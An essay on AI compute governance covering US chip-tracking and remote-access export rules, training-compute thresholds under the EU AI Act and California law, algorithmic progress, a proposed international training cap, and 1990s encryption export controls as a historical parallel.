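Supporters reply that the bill demands none of these. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause that bars reading the law as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's operation, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The clause answers the fear that Washington could turn off a foreign customer's computers, but it only partly answers the security objection, because software that responds to outside messages is one more thing for an attacker to probe, even if it can't switch anything off.

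The claim that tracking is infeasible has become hard to defend. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said in November that Nvidia staff had told him in technical discussions, though never in writing, that the company could track its chips (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia did not comment, but it sells a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that lets customers monitor chips across data centres and can indicate which country they are in. On 30 November the company announced that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to adopt the tool.

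Lawmakers have added the Chip Security Act and two related measures to the annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. At the present rate of growth, a consignment equal to 4% of a year's chip sales when the ban begins would equal about 1% when it ends, so even a temporary ban removes most of a delayed shipment's value. The MATCH Act addresses Chinese production by pressing the Netherlands, Japan and other allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment. Negotiators softened it, and companies such as ASML could still service restricted machines in China with American permission. Beijing had denounced the three measures in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

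A statute would be harder to reverse than the licensing decisions of the past four years, since a president can drop a rule, but not a statute, by announcing that officials will stop enforcing it. The Commerce Department would still choose the tracking mechanism, and the Blackwell ban could expire after 18 months. The bill would also make the department require licences for remote access to AI chips, on which it issued its own rule in November. A senior House Republican released the final text on 8 December 2026, and Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the House could vote on it that week. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

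## The 2026 rule on remote use of AI chips

A company in Shanghai can train a model on chips in Malaysia without bringing any chips into China. It rents time on the machines, sends its program and data over the network, and downloads the finished weights. An inspector who visits the data centre will find every chip where the seller said it would be, and a ping will confirm the location. In Innis's terms, the cluster is hard to move, like stone, but remote access makes its use as easy to transport as papyrus.

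Chinese companies have rented chips this way quite openly. Tan (2026) lists several cases in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in south-east Asia. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s.

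None of this was smuggling, because BIS had concluded in January 2009 that its export regulations did not cover supplying computing power through the cloud. It repeated this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a note from the law firm Wiley Rein. An American company needed a licence to send a server to a company in Shanghai or to that company's subsidiary in Malaysia, but a Malaysian data-centre operator could buy the same server and rent its computing power to either one.

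### What the rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) narrowed this gap with an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it. The rule came into force on 19 November 2026, and comments are open until 19 January 2027. According to the official announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written.

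The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) uses the term "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" throughout. The change follows an executive order on vocabulary and does not limit the rule to systems more intelligent than people.

The rule creates an end-use licence, based on what a data centre does with its chips. Anyone who exports or re-exports advanced AI chips, or transfers them within a foreign country, needs this licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that supplies significant computing power to certain companies. These are companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. The embargo list includes China and more than 20 countries in total. The rule covers data centres "wherever located", although *Commerce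 moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes it as applying to data centres inside those countries. Officials will decide applications case by case.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, or 330 of the newer B200s. INF Tech's chips would total about seven times the threshold, and Tencent's about 45 times. Barnett estimated that training a frontier model takes at least 10,000 GPUs, so the rule also covers customers who could not train a leading model but could adapt one, or run one for many users. Unless BIS raises the threshold, the rule will cover more of these smaller customers as chips get faster.

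The rule also creates a country licence for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add other countries. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent can receive chips in the five countries without this licence if the seller files the required reports, which Stan describes as monthly. This exemption does not cover the end-use licence.

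Smaller provisions tighten the checks on factories that make or package chips for designers in countries that now need a licence, and formally repeal the AI Diffusion Rule.

### One sale, from chipmaker to tenant

Suppose an American company wants to sell servers containing 1,000 H100s to a Malaysian data-centre operator. The seller needs a country licence, because the servers are going to Malaysia and the operator is not American. The seller must also find out who will use the chips. If the operator has promised all of them to a Singapore company whose ultimate parent is in Shanghai, that tenant will receive nearly 16 million units of TPP, and the sale also needs an end-use licence.

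The seller cannot avoid this by not asking. Under American export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it from a deliberate failure to find out. The rule therefore requires exporters and data centres to check whether anyone in the listed countries owns or controls their customers, directly or indirectly. In this example, the tenant's address and registration are in Singapore, so only the ownership check would show that the sale needs an end-use licence.

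If the operator had no Chinese customers when it bought the servers but rents them to the Singapore company a year later, it needs the end-use licence. American law treats a change of use within a country as a transfer, even if nobody moves the machine. The requirement also applies to a company that bought the servers second-hand, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains. Building the chips into a foreign-made product does not remove the requirement, because the usual exemption for products with a small share of American content does not apply.

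The tenant does not submit an application, but the other parties rely on the information it gives them. The rule covers indirect access, so if the tenant is a cloud company that resells computing power, the operator also has to know about the tenant's customers. The operator may also need to know what the chips are used for. A commercial recommender system, which chooses the products or videos to show a user, does not need an end-use licence. But the same chips can run a recommender in the morning and train a language model in the afternoon, and Tan notes that cloud providers generally say they do not monitor their customers' work.

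If the tenant rents only 700 H100s, the total is about 11 million units, which is below the threshold. If it also rents 200 from the same operator in Thailand, and the operator has networked the two sites to share work, BIS adds them together, and the total of about 14 million exceeds the threshold. If the tenant rents the 200 from an unconnected company instead, neither supplier appears to need an end-use licence. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on both the threshold and how BIS adds up sites.

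Data centres that were already supplying this much computing power to Chinese companies when the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". In May 2026 BIS told "bona fide" data-centre operators that they could keep using their chips until further notice, but it did not define the term (Holland & Knight, 2026). Morrison Foerster thinks some of the November rule's statements about the legality of earlier rentals are contestable, so operators may also face questions about past business.

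### Headquarters instead of location

A control based on location gives buyers a reason to move to another country. If chips for Malaysia need a licence, a buyer can try Vietnam, and Washington then has to add Vietnam to the list. The end-use licence avoids this problem because it depends on where the customer is headquartered, not where the chips are. It applies to Tencent's supplier in Japan, for example, although Japan is not one of the five listed countries. BIS calls the new control, which covers tenants, a "logical extension" of the parent-company test it has used for buyers since 2023.

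However, ownership is much harder to observe than a data centre, which satellites can photograph. Tan describes how shell companies can hide a tenant's owners, how a virtual private network can disguise where a user is connecting from, and how a customer can spread one training job over several clusters so that no single supplier sees its full size. A company founded in China could also move its parent company to Singapore without moving its staff. The required ownership checks might reveal this, but it is unclear whether the licence requirement would still apply, because it depends on where the parent is headquartered.

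Rented computing power is easier to cut off than smuggled chips or leaked weights because the operator can end access immediately, and nobody has to recover anything from China. But the customer keeps whatever it has already downloaded. If BIS refuses a licence in 2027, a Chinese company may be unable to train its next model in Malaysia, but it will still have the one it trained there in 2026.

Only the operator can cut the tenant off directly, and Washington will usually learn who the tenant is from the operator's records. Foreign companies that earn money from the tenants keep these records, whereas the scribes who kept the accounts in Innis's Egypt worked for the crown. Under an earlier chip rule, from January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security had already required licence applicants to list remote users from China and seven other places, and required the companies receiving the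 chips to screen their customers. The new rule extends this kind of checking to data centres around the world.

Host governments could help a great deal, since a Malaysian regulator, for example, can inspect a Malaysian company on its own authority. To encourage them to help, the rule threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the American export system. Companies and individuals involved in evasion risk being put on the Entity List, the American register of foreign parties that need special permission to buy controlled goods.

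The threat of losing access to future chips may matter more to an operator than a fine. By the rule's measure, a B200 has about 2.3 times the computing power of an H100, so a data centre that cannot buy newer generations will find it harder to compete with those that can. The threat is strong as long as Nvidia and its American competitors sell the best chips. Tan reported in May that Chinese suppliers were very short of chips to export, which helps Washington for now. If that shortage ends, an operator could refuse to open its records and buy from Huawei instead.

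### The case for the rule and the objections

Supporters of the rule argue that if the aim is to limit what Chinese companies can train, it makes little sense to forbid the sale of a chip while allowing the same customer to use it over the network. Tan considers the cloud more than sufficient for training frontier models, analysing intelligence and most commercial work, though it cannot replace a chip inside an autonomous weapon. Supporters also expect to gain bargaining power, because an offer to license a slightly better chip is worth more to Beijing if Chinese companies cannot already rent that chip in Johor.

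Some critics doubt that the problem is large enough to be worth addressing. Tan notes that INF Tech's 2,300 chips could fine-tune a frontier model but were far too few to train a new one. This is a fair point about INF Tech, but Tencent's 15,000 B200s are already within Barnett's range for frontier training.

A more serious objection is that Washington can cut off access to rented American chips only once. While Chinese companies depended on those chips, the United States could have cut them off in a crisis. Acting early gives the companies and Beijing a reason to build up Chinese chipmaking sooner. The United States also gives up a source of intelligence, because American law lets the government collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad. Tan leaves open how much that information is worth. The loss would be smaller where the provider is not American, as with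 at least some of these rentals.

Beijing can also retaliate. In 2025, after Washington extended its controls to Chinese companies' majority-owned subsidiaries, China imposed sweeping restrictions on rare-earth exports. Tan puts China's share of the world's magnet manufacturing at 93%. On 17 November, the day after the new rule appeared, China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

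The costs of compliance will fall mostly on data-centre operators, who have to investigate their customers and may lose some of them. Many Chinese customers in south-east Asia have reserved computing power for five to seven years, so a refused licence could leave an operator with expensive machines and no paying customer. The country licence also puts local companies at a disadvantage, because a Malaysian operator needs official permission for each purchase, while an American competitor in Malaysia can receive the same chips if the seller files reports. American cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. One argument for treating them differently is security, since American officials can reach their head offices, but the host governments whose cooperation the rule depends on may see it as protection for American business.

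The choice of countries is open to question too. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department gives no country-by-country evidence of diversion and does not show how much of the problem it could have solved by enforcing existing rules. The gap in Malaysia's trade figures with China makes its inclusion easy to understand, but the public case for including Brazil is much weaker.

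Enforcement capacity may be the tightest limit on the rule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has found that BIS is already stretched by its work on hardware exports. The bureau must now also process licences for five busy markets and determine who owns data-centre tenants around the world. Delays would keep legitimate customers waiting for chips that lose value every month, but if the bureau hurries, it will have to rely on what operators tell it.

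### The Remote Access Security Act

The rule does little about data centres inside the United States. It requires a licence only when someone exports chips or transfers them abroad, so a Chinese company could still rent chips that an American cloud company installs in Virginia. Tan warned six months before the rule appeared that restricting only foreign data centres would push Chinese companies towards American ones. Chinese companies have probably preferred foreign data centres until now because American agencies can more easily monitor those in the United States, but a company with no foreign option may accept the closer monitoring.

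The Remote Access Security Act would close both routes by bringing remote access under export law. BIS could then require a licence for the rental, even if nobody had exported a chip, and could punish cloud companies that broke the rules. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that BIS needs this clearer authority, but considers the Senate version's definition of cloud infrastructure too narrow. The Act would not require BIS to use its new power, though Tan suggests that just having the power might be useful in negotiations.

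An earlier version of the Remote Access Security Act passed the House in 2024 and stalled in the Senate. Representative Mike Lawler, who calls cloud rentals the "weakest link" in the export controls, introduced the current version in April 2025, and the House passed it on 12 January 2026, as Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* records. It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to *Remote Access Security Act* on Congress.wiki, an unofficial legislative tracker. The Senate's version has two Republican and two Democratic sponsors, but the Senate has not passed either bill.

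On 3 December, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, endorsed a group of chip measures for the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cites Politico. The three named bills that lawmakers added do not include the Remote Access Security Act, so the defence bill's own clause on remote access would have to serve part of that act's purpose.

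## Legal thresholds based on training compute

Export controls limit who can obtain computing power. Other laws let developers buy and rent as much as they like but impose extra duties once a training run exceeds a set amount of compute. Developers have to plan a run well in advance, before anyone can be sure what the model will be able to do, so training compute gives regulators an early, easily measured sign of which models deserve attention. This works only while those models need enough compute to cross the threshold.

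### The European and Californian numbers

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The Act sets no compute threshold for identifying these models, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) supply one. A model normally counts if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion weights on a large amount of data takes roughly 10²³ operations. The threshold is only an indicator, and a model that can only transcribe speech falls outside the definition even if its training took 10²⁴ operations. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10²³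 when the guidelines came out in July 2025.

Developers of general-purpose models must document them for regulators and for companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act itself sets a higher threshold, 10²⁵ operations, above which the law presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" and poses a systemic risk. The developer must also test such a model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware from intruders. An open licence exempts developers from some of the paperwork only if their model is below this threshold.

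A developer has two weeks to notify the Commission after a model's training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP, or after learning that it will. Because companies reserve their chips before training, the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the main run begins. A developer may argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but it must prove this and comply in the meantime. The Commission can also classify a model as posing systemic risk when it is below the threshold, if its capabilities or impact are comparable to those of models above it.

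These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply (European Commission, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*). The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). So far the Commission's AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies, and it expects to use its formal powers when those discussions fall short (CADE, *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*). In November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

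California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original run. These developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report models above the same threshold to the federal government, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

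The European rules apply to any developer that offers a model in the EU, including one based in California or Hangzhou, wherever its chips are. A developer based outside the EU must normally appoint a representative there. If a developer clearly excludes the EU from distribution, a company that builds the model into a product for European customers takes on the developer's duties. The EU therefore has considerable influence over companies that want European customers, but very little over other laboratories.

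### Counting the operations

The Commission's guidelines let developers estimate training compute from the hardware or from the design of the model. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed they achieve and the running time. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 10,000 of them running at 40% of their peak would reach 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days. The design method usually assumes six operations per weight for every token, or fragment of a word, in the training data. A model with 100 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens would need 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the European threshold.

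Both methods use the developer's own figures. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that no government has an independent technical way to check them or to confirm that a company has disclosed every relevant run. Counting a data centre's chips shows only what they could have trained, and regulators get most records of actual runs from the companies they regulate.

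### How fast the number wears out

Even if every company reports honestly, the threshold loses its meaning as developers learn to do more with less. Algorithmic progress means that each year a developer needs less compute to reach a given capability. Suppose the capability needs C₁ operations today and the requirement falls by a factor of r each year. After t years it needs C₁ divided by r to the power t. The time until it needs only a smaller amount, C₂, is then

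t = ln(C₁/C₂) / ln(r)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Barnett cites estimates of r from 3 to 60. At the low end, a capability that needs 10²⁵ operations today will need 10²³ after about 4.2 years. At the high end, it will take 1.1 years. A model that the law now presumes to be a systemic risk would then barely count as a general-purpose model.

The high figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett works. MIRI favours strict limits on AI development. The analysis fitted a rate of decline to the compute that later models needed to reach each of several capability levels. A weighted average gave a decline of about 60-fold a year, and the median was 16-fold. The author forecast about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% range from 2 to 200.

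At the other extreme, *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* puts the gain at about 1.6-fold a year, but holds the training data and model size fixed. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the compute required falls several-fold a year, perhaps tenfold or more, and that much of the gain may come from better data. The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The broader measure matters for a legal threshold because a training run that falls below the threshold escapes the law whether better data or a better algorithm reduced its compute.

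| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Years from 10²⁵ to 10²³ |
|---|---|---|
| *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* | 1.6-fold | 9.8 |
| Barnett, low end | 3-fold | 4.2 |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 1.7 |
| Barnett, high end | 60-fold | 1.1 |

All of these times rest on the doubtful assumption that the rate stays constant. If the 60-fold rate had held since the AI Act entered into force, a capability that took 10²⁵ operations then would now take less than 10²¹, or about three minutes on 10,000 H100s, which is hard to believe.

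The rate of algorithmic progress may also depend on how much compute a developer has. An earlier estimate put the gain in training efficiency from algorithms between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested important innovations from those years by removing them one at a time. In small training runs, these innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and the researchers estimated that innovations they had not tested added less than another tenfold. Much of the remaining gain appeared only in larger runs. A developer with few chips may therefore benefit much less from new algorithms than the overall estimate implies, and thresholds may lose their effect more slowly for small developers than for large ones.

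Controls on chips might also slow the algorithmic progress that erodes compute thresholds, since researchers need compute to test new algorithms. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. In this model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of task length. The paper calls one of its assumptions contestable because it rules out AI systems rapidly improving their own software without more hardware. The paper estimates algorithmic progress at about 3.5-fold a year, near the bottom of Barnett's range.

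### Capability without a large training run

A developer can also make a finished model more capable by running it for longer. The model might write out a long chain of reasoning, or produce many answers from which a program selects the best. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) illustrates this inference scaling with a capability that would take 10²⁶ training operations if the model answered in a single pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ if it could reason at length. The paper compares thresholds in the EU, the revoked American order and Britain's voluntary code, and none of them imposes any duty on inference.

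Unlike algorithmic progress, inference scaling requires the user to pay for extra computation each time they run the model. Barnett notes that dangerous amounts of inference scaling may be possible only on large clusters. In that case, export controls on chips could restrict a use that the training threshold missed.

Fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model, is another gap. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same amount of additional data takes more compute to process in a larger model. But this means the allowance grows with the compute used for the original model. If the first developer used 10²⁶ operations, another company could normally use 3.3 × 10²⁵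 to modify the model without taking on those duties, although a new model trained with that much compute would be well above the systemic-risk threshold. The legal question is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or risk, and a small amount of well-chosen training can do that. The Commission concedes that few modifications may meet the compute criterion at present and describes it as forward-looking.

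Distributed training makes unreported training runs harder to detect. Chips usually have to be close together during training because they exchange results after every small step. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites exchange and average their changes, so ordinary internet connections are fast enough. Operations at every site still count toward the total, so a developer that uses ten small sites has the same legal duties as one that uses a single cluster. But if the developer doesn't report the run, satellite images and electricity records are less likely to reveal it.

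Public training runs over the internet remain well below the thresholds for the most advanced models. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on a trillion tokens using machines on three continents. At six operations per weight per token, the run took about 6 × 10²² operations. In 2026 Lidin and colleagues trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, on about 1.1 trillion tokens, then the largest public run of its kind. It took roughly 5 × 10²³ operations, eight times as many as INTELLECT-1 but a twentieth of the European systemic-risk threshold. Frontier companies are also publishing research on these methods. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious transfers, but expects that a competent adversary might evade the providers' checks.

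### Whether small developers catch up

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that developers with small budgets will eventually be able to train models that perform nearly as well as the best ones. Its mathematical model compares a "meek" developer, who never spends more than $1,000 on a training run, with a leader whose budget starts at the same amount and grows exponentially.

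The argument depends on diminishing returns. A language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, falls as training compute C rises:

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of compute removes the 1.7. Ten times as much compute reduces the rest by only about 30%. Each year, better hardware buys 1.4 times as many operations per dollar and better algorithms make each operation 2.8 times as effective, so the meek developer's effective compute grows 3.9-fold. The leader gets the same improvements and also spends about 3.6 times as much each year, for a total growth of 14-fold. If both start with C₀ operations, the difference in their losses after t years is

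1070 × C₀^(−0.155) × (3.9^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t))

With a starting budget of $1,000, which buys 10²⁰ operations, the gap rises to about 0.20 after 3.3 years. It then shrinks to 0.09 after ten years, when the leader is spending over 300,000 times as much as the meek developer, and to 0.01 after twenty.

By the same numbers, a legal threshold would catch little. After 8.4 years, $1,000 buys as much effective training as 10²⁵ operations would have given at the start. But the law counts actual operations, and the chips perform only about 1.7 × 10²¹ of those, well below even the 10²³ indicator.

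Gundlach and colleagues reach this conclusion by assuming that both developers train models to predict the same fixed body of human text, so the leader eventually runs out of things to learn. They are unsure whether the result holds for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the outcomes of its own attempts, or for training on AI-generated data. Leading developers now use both heavily. Even a tiny difference in loss can matter greatly in a contest, for example if one system finds a security flaw that another overlooks. The conclusion also assumes that the leader shares its algorithmic progress. If it keeps its best methods secret, the estimate that the meek developer improves 2.8-fold each year is too high.

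The evidence so far is mixed. Among models that cost between 50 cents and a dollar per million tokens to use, the best have come much closer to the overall leaders on a standard test of knowledge and reasoning. But these are prices for using models, not for training them. When the paper compared models by their number of weights, a rough substitute for training compute, the gap seemed constant or growing. Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs, may also explain some of the convergence. The evidence that people can cheaply use a nearly leading model is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they can cheaply train one.

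### Raising the number or lowering it

The AI Act allows the Commission to change the 10²⁵ threshold without new legislation, but it is hard to decide whether to raise or lower it. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, whose training compute has doubled about every six months. The threshold would have to rise to 1.6 × 10²⁶ after two years to keep pace with those models. If the aim is instead to keep covering models with a particular dangerous capability, the threshold would have to fall over the same period, to about 10²⁴ at the low end of Barnett's range and much further at the high end.

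Political pressure is mostly to raise the threshold. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, published in April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) expected tens of models to pass 10²⁵ within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update. Erben and colleagues, for example, proposed 10²⁶ with periodic reviews. A review was among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but the Commission had not committed to a change. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the Act, began to apply on 27 July, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). In September, Ansari still listed 10²⁵ as the threshold in force.

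A higher threshold would save companies and regulators a lot of work on models that are no longer exceptional. It would also remove the presumption of systemic risk from models just as capable as those that worried legislators in 2023. A model that could help somebody make a biological weapon does not become safer when more capable models appear. Frequent revision also has a political drawback. Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue in *The LLM Mirage* that officials can easily renegotiate a compute threshold when priorities change, because the number does not define the harm they want to prevent. They add that some military uses need very little compute. The Ukrainian army, for instance, uses models with only millions of weights on small, widely available processors.

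Supporters of thresholds mostly defend them as a first filter. Officials use an estimate of training compute to choose which models to examine, and tests of the finished models then show whether they are dangerous. The European law works partly like this, since developers can contest the presumption and the Commission can add a smaller model. However, officials can more easily correct the mistake of including a harmless large model, whose developer has every reason to complain, than that of missing a dangerous small one, whose developer may say nothing. Kembery (2024) observes in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* that developers below the threshold largely decide for themselves whether a model is safe to release. Somebody therefore needs to test smaller models too, and that work grows as more people become able to train them.

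### An international cap on training

The proposed international agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted in 2025, which Barnett discusses, would prohibit training runs above a certain compute threshold instead of attaching duties to them. Governments would move all clusters above a much smaller size into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory and check each other's compliance. Monitoring equipment would have to distinguish prohibited training from ordinary use, because people could continue to run existing models.

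The agreement would also restrict research that makes training more efficient or easier to distribute. Suppose governments cap training at a tenth of the compute that a dangerous model needs. By the formula for t, without restrictions on research, that margin would last 2.1 years if the requirement falls 3-fold a year, and under seven months if it falls 60-fold. Barnett suggests interviewing researchers regularly, and thinks a secret programme would be easier to notice because few people can advance the frontier. The proposal therefore relies partly on scarce skill, as the Egyptian priests' monopoly on writing did. AI systems that can do the research themselves would make that skill much less scarce.

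The diplomatic obstacles are just as serious. Each government would need to be confident that the others had no hidden clusters, including on military sites. Barnett compares this with the American and Soviet inspections under the START nuclear treaties, but accepts that today's leaders are unlikely to agree to such intrusive inspections. He therefore recommends more modest steps that would keep the option open, such as location checks on new chips and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment.

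To show why he thinks governments should act early, Barnett lists 15 ways in which they could lose the ability to restrain AI and judges how hard each would be to reverse:

| | Reversible | Difficult | Almost impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Subversion of chip monitoring | Untracked existing chips; untracked production of new chips | |
| Training thresholds | | Distributed training; failed research restrictions | Algorithmic progress; new paradigms and inference scaling |
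| Dangerous models | | | Development; public release; release of autonomous models |
| Politics | Influence of AI companies; refusal of verification; weak deterrence | Public dependence on AI; geopolitical change | |

Everything in the last column involves knowledge or files that people can copy, and none of the hardware losses is there. That fits the contrast between heavy and light media reasonably well, although the ratings are Barnett's judgements, not measurements. He also warns that a very wide spread of chips might be irreversible in practice. Still, a government that loses track of a cluster may find it again, and the chips will age in the meantime. Nobody can make researchers forget a more efficient way to train a model, so a threshold based on the old method will stop working unless it is changed.

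## Encryption code in the 1990s

The United States has tried once before to control a text that anyone could copy, when it treated encryption software as an arms export. This software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Governments and armies long had the science of encryption largely to themselves, but by the early 1990s a free program on a home computer could encrypt messages well enough that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, could not easily read them.

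The State Department listed encryption software on the United States Munitions List, along with tanks, body armour and radar. The list covered software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information", according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996). Exporters of such software needed a licence, and Congress had barred the courts from reviewing what officials put on the list. An exporter unsure whether the list covered a product could ask the department for a ruling.

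### The book and the disk

Philip Karn, an American network engineer, used that procedure to test the rules. In February 1994 he asked about *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that prints the source code of many encryption methods. Source code is the version of a program that people write and read. Another program, a compiler, turns it into object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. Robinson (1994), in *Response to CJ request for Applied Cryptography*, replied for the State Department that the book was in the public domain and so needed no licence from the department, but that this ruling did not cover disks. A week later Karn asked about a floppy disk containing the same code. Karn (1994) told the department that the only relevant issue was whether it mattered if the code was on paper or on a magnetic disk.

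In a second letter, Robinson (1994) classed the disk as a munition. Each program was in its own file, ready to compile, and he called this an "added value" to anyone building encryption into a product. Karn appealed twice. The U.S. State Department (1994) answered that the public-domain exemption applied only to technical information, not to encryption software. In its final refusal, the U.S. State Department (1995) said it controlled the disk "because it can function to encrypt communications", regardless of any information the disk might also contain.

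By this account the department was governing what the code could do, not the medium or the ideas. But the code in the book would encrypt messages just as well once somebody had typed it in. Karn (2000), in *The Applied Cryptography Case*, joked that the government had apparently decided foreigners could not type. When he sued, Judge Charles Richey of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found the distinction rational because Karn had conceded that using the printed code took more time and effort. The medium therefore mattered as a rough measure of the labour needed to use the code. Innis counted paper as a light medium, but here it was the slower of the two, because a computer could not run printed code.

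Richey ruled against Karn in March 1996. He assumed, without deciding, that the code was speech, but held that the government could restrict it because the restriction was meant to protect intelligence gathering, not to suppress an idea. Karn objected that the same code was already available abroad. Richey declined to examine this because he considered it a foreign policy judgement for the President.

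### Scanning PGP

Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email, in 1991. He hurried the release because a Senate bill urged makers of communications systems to give the government access to readable messages, and he feared that Congress would soon outlaw programs like his. PGP spread abroad, and federal prosecutors spent three years investigating him for illegal export before dropping the case in 1996.

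While the investigation was under way, MIT Press published PGP's entire source code as a book. Zimmermann (1995) explained in *Author's preface to the book* that it would be politically difficult to ban the export of something people could find in a public library, and that readers could scan the pages back into a computer. Distributors shipped the book abroad although the State Department had not cleared it for export. By September 1995, Hortmann (1995), a mathematician in Bremen, was describing in *new source of PGP sourcecode* how to rebuild PGP from scanned pages, and telling other cryptographers that any bookshop could supply the book.

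Activists repeated this on a larger scale in 1997. They bought the source code of PGP 5.0 in 12 printed volumes, totaling more than 6,000 pages, and took it to Norway. According to Financial Cryptography (2008), a website on the subject, more than 70 people worked for over 1,000 hours to scan and correct it. If that is their combined total, each page took about ten minutes. The corrected code appeared on a University of Oslo website in August, about two months after the books came out.

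By then a copy of the finished program had already appeared on a Dutch server, presumably as an illegal export, according to The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned*. The scanning therefore gave Europeans a copy they could defend as legal, not their first copy. It was unclear whether any American court had approved the method, according to IEEE Cipher's *PGP 5.0 Source Code Exported*. The control caused a delay of a couple of months for people who wanted to obey the law and barely delayed anyone else.
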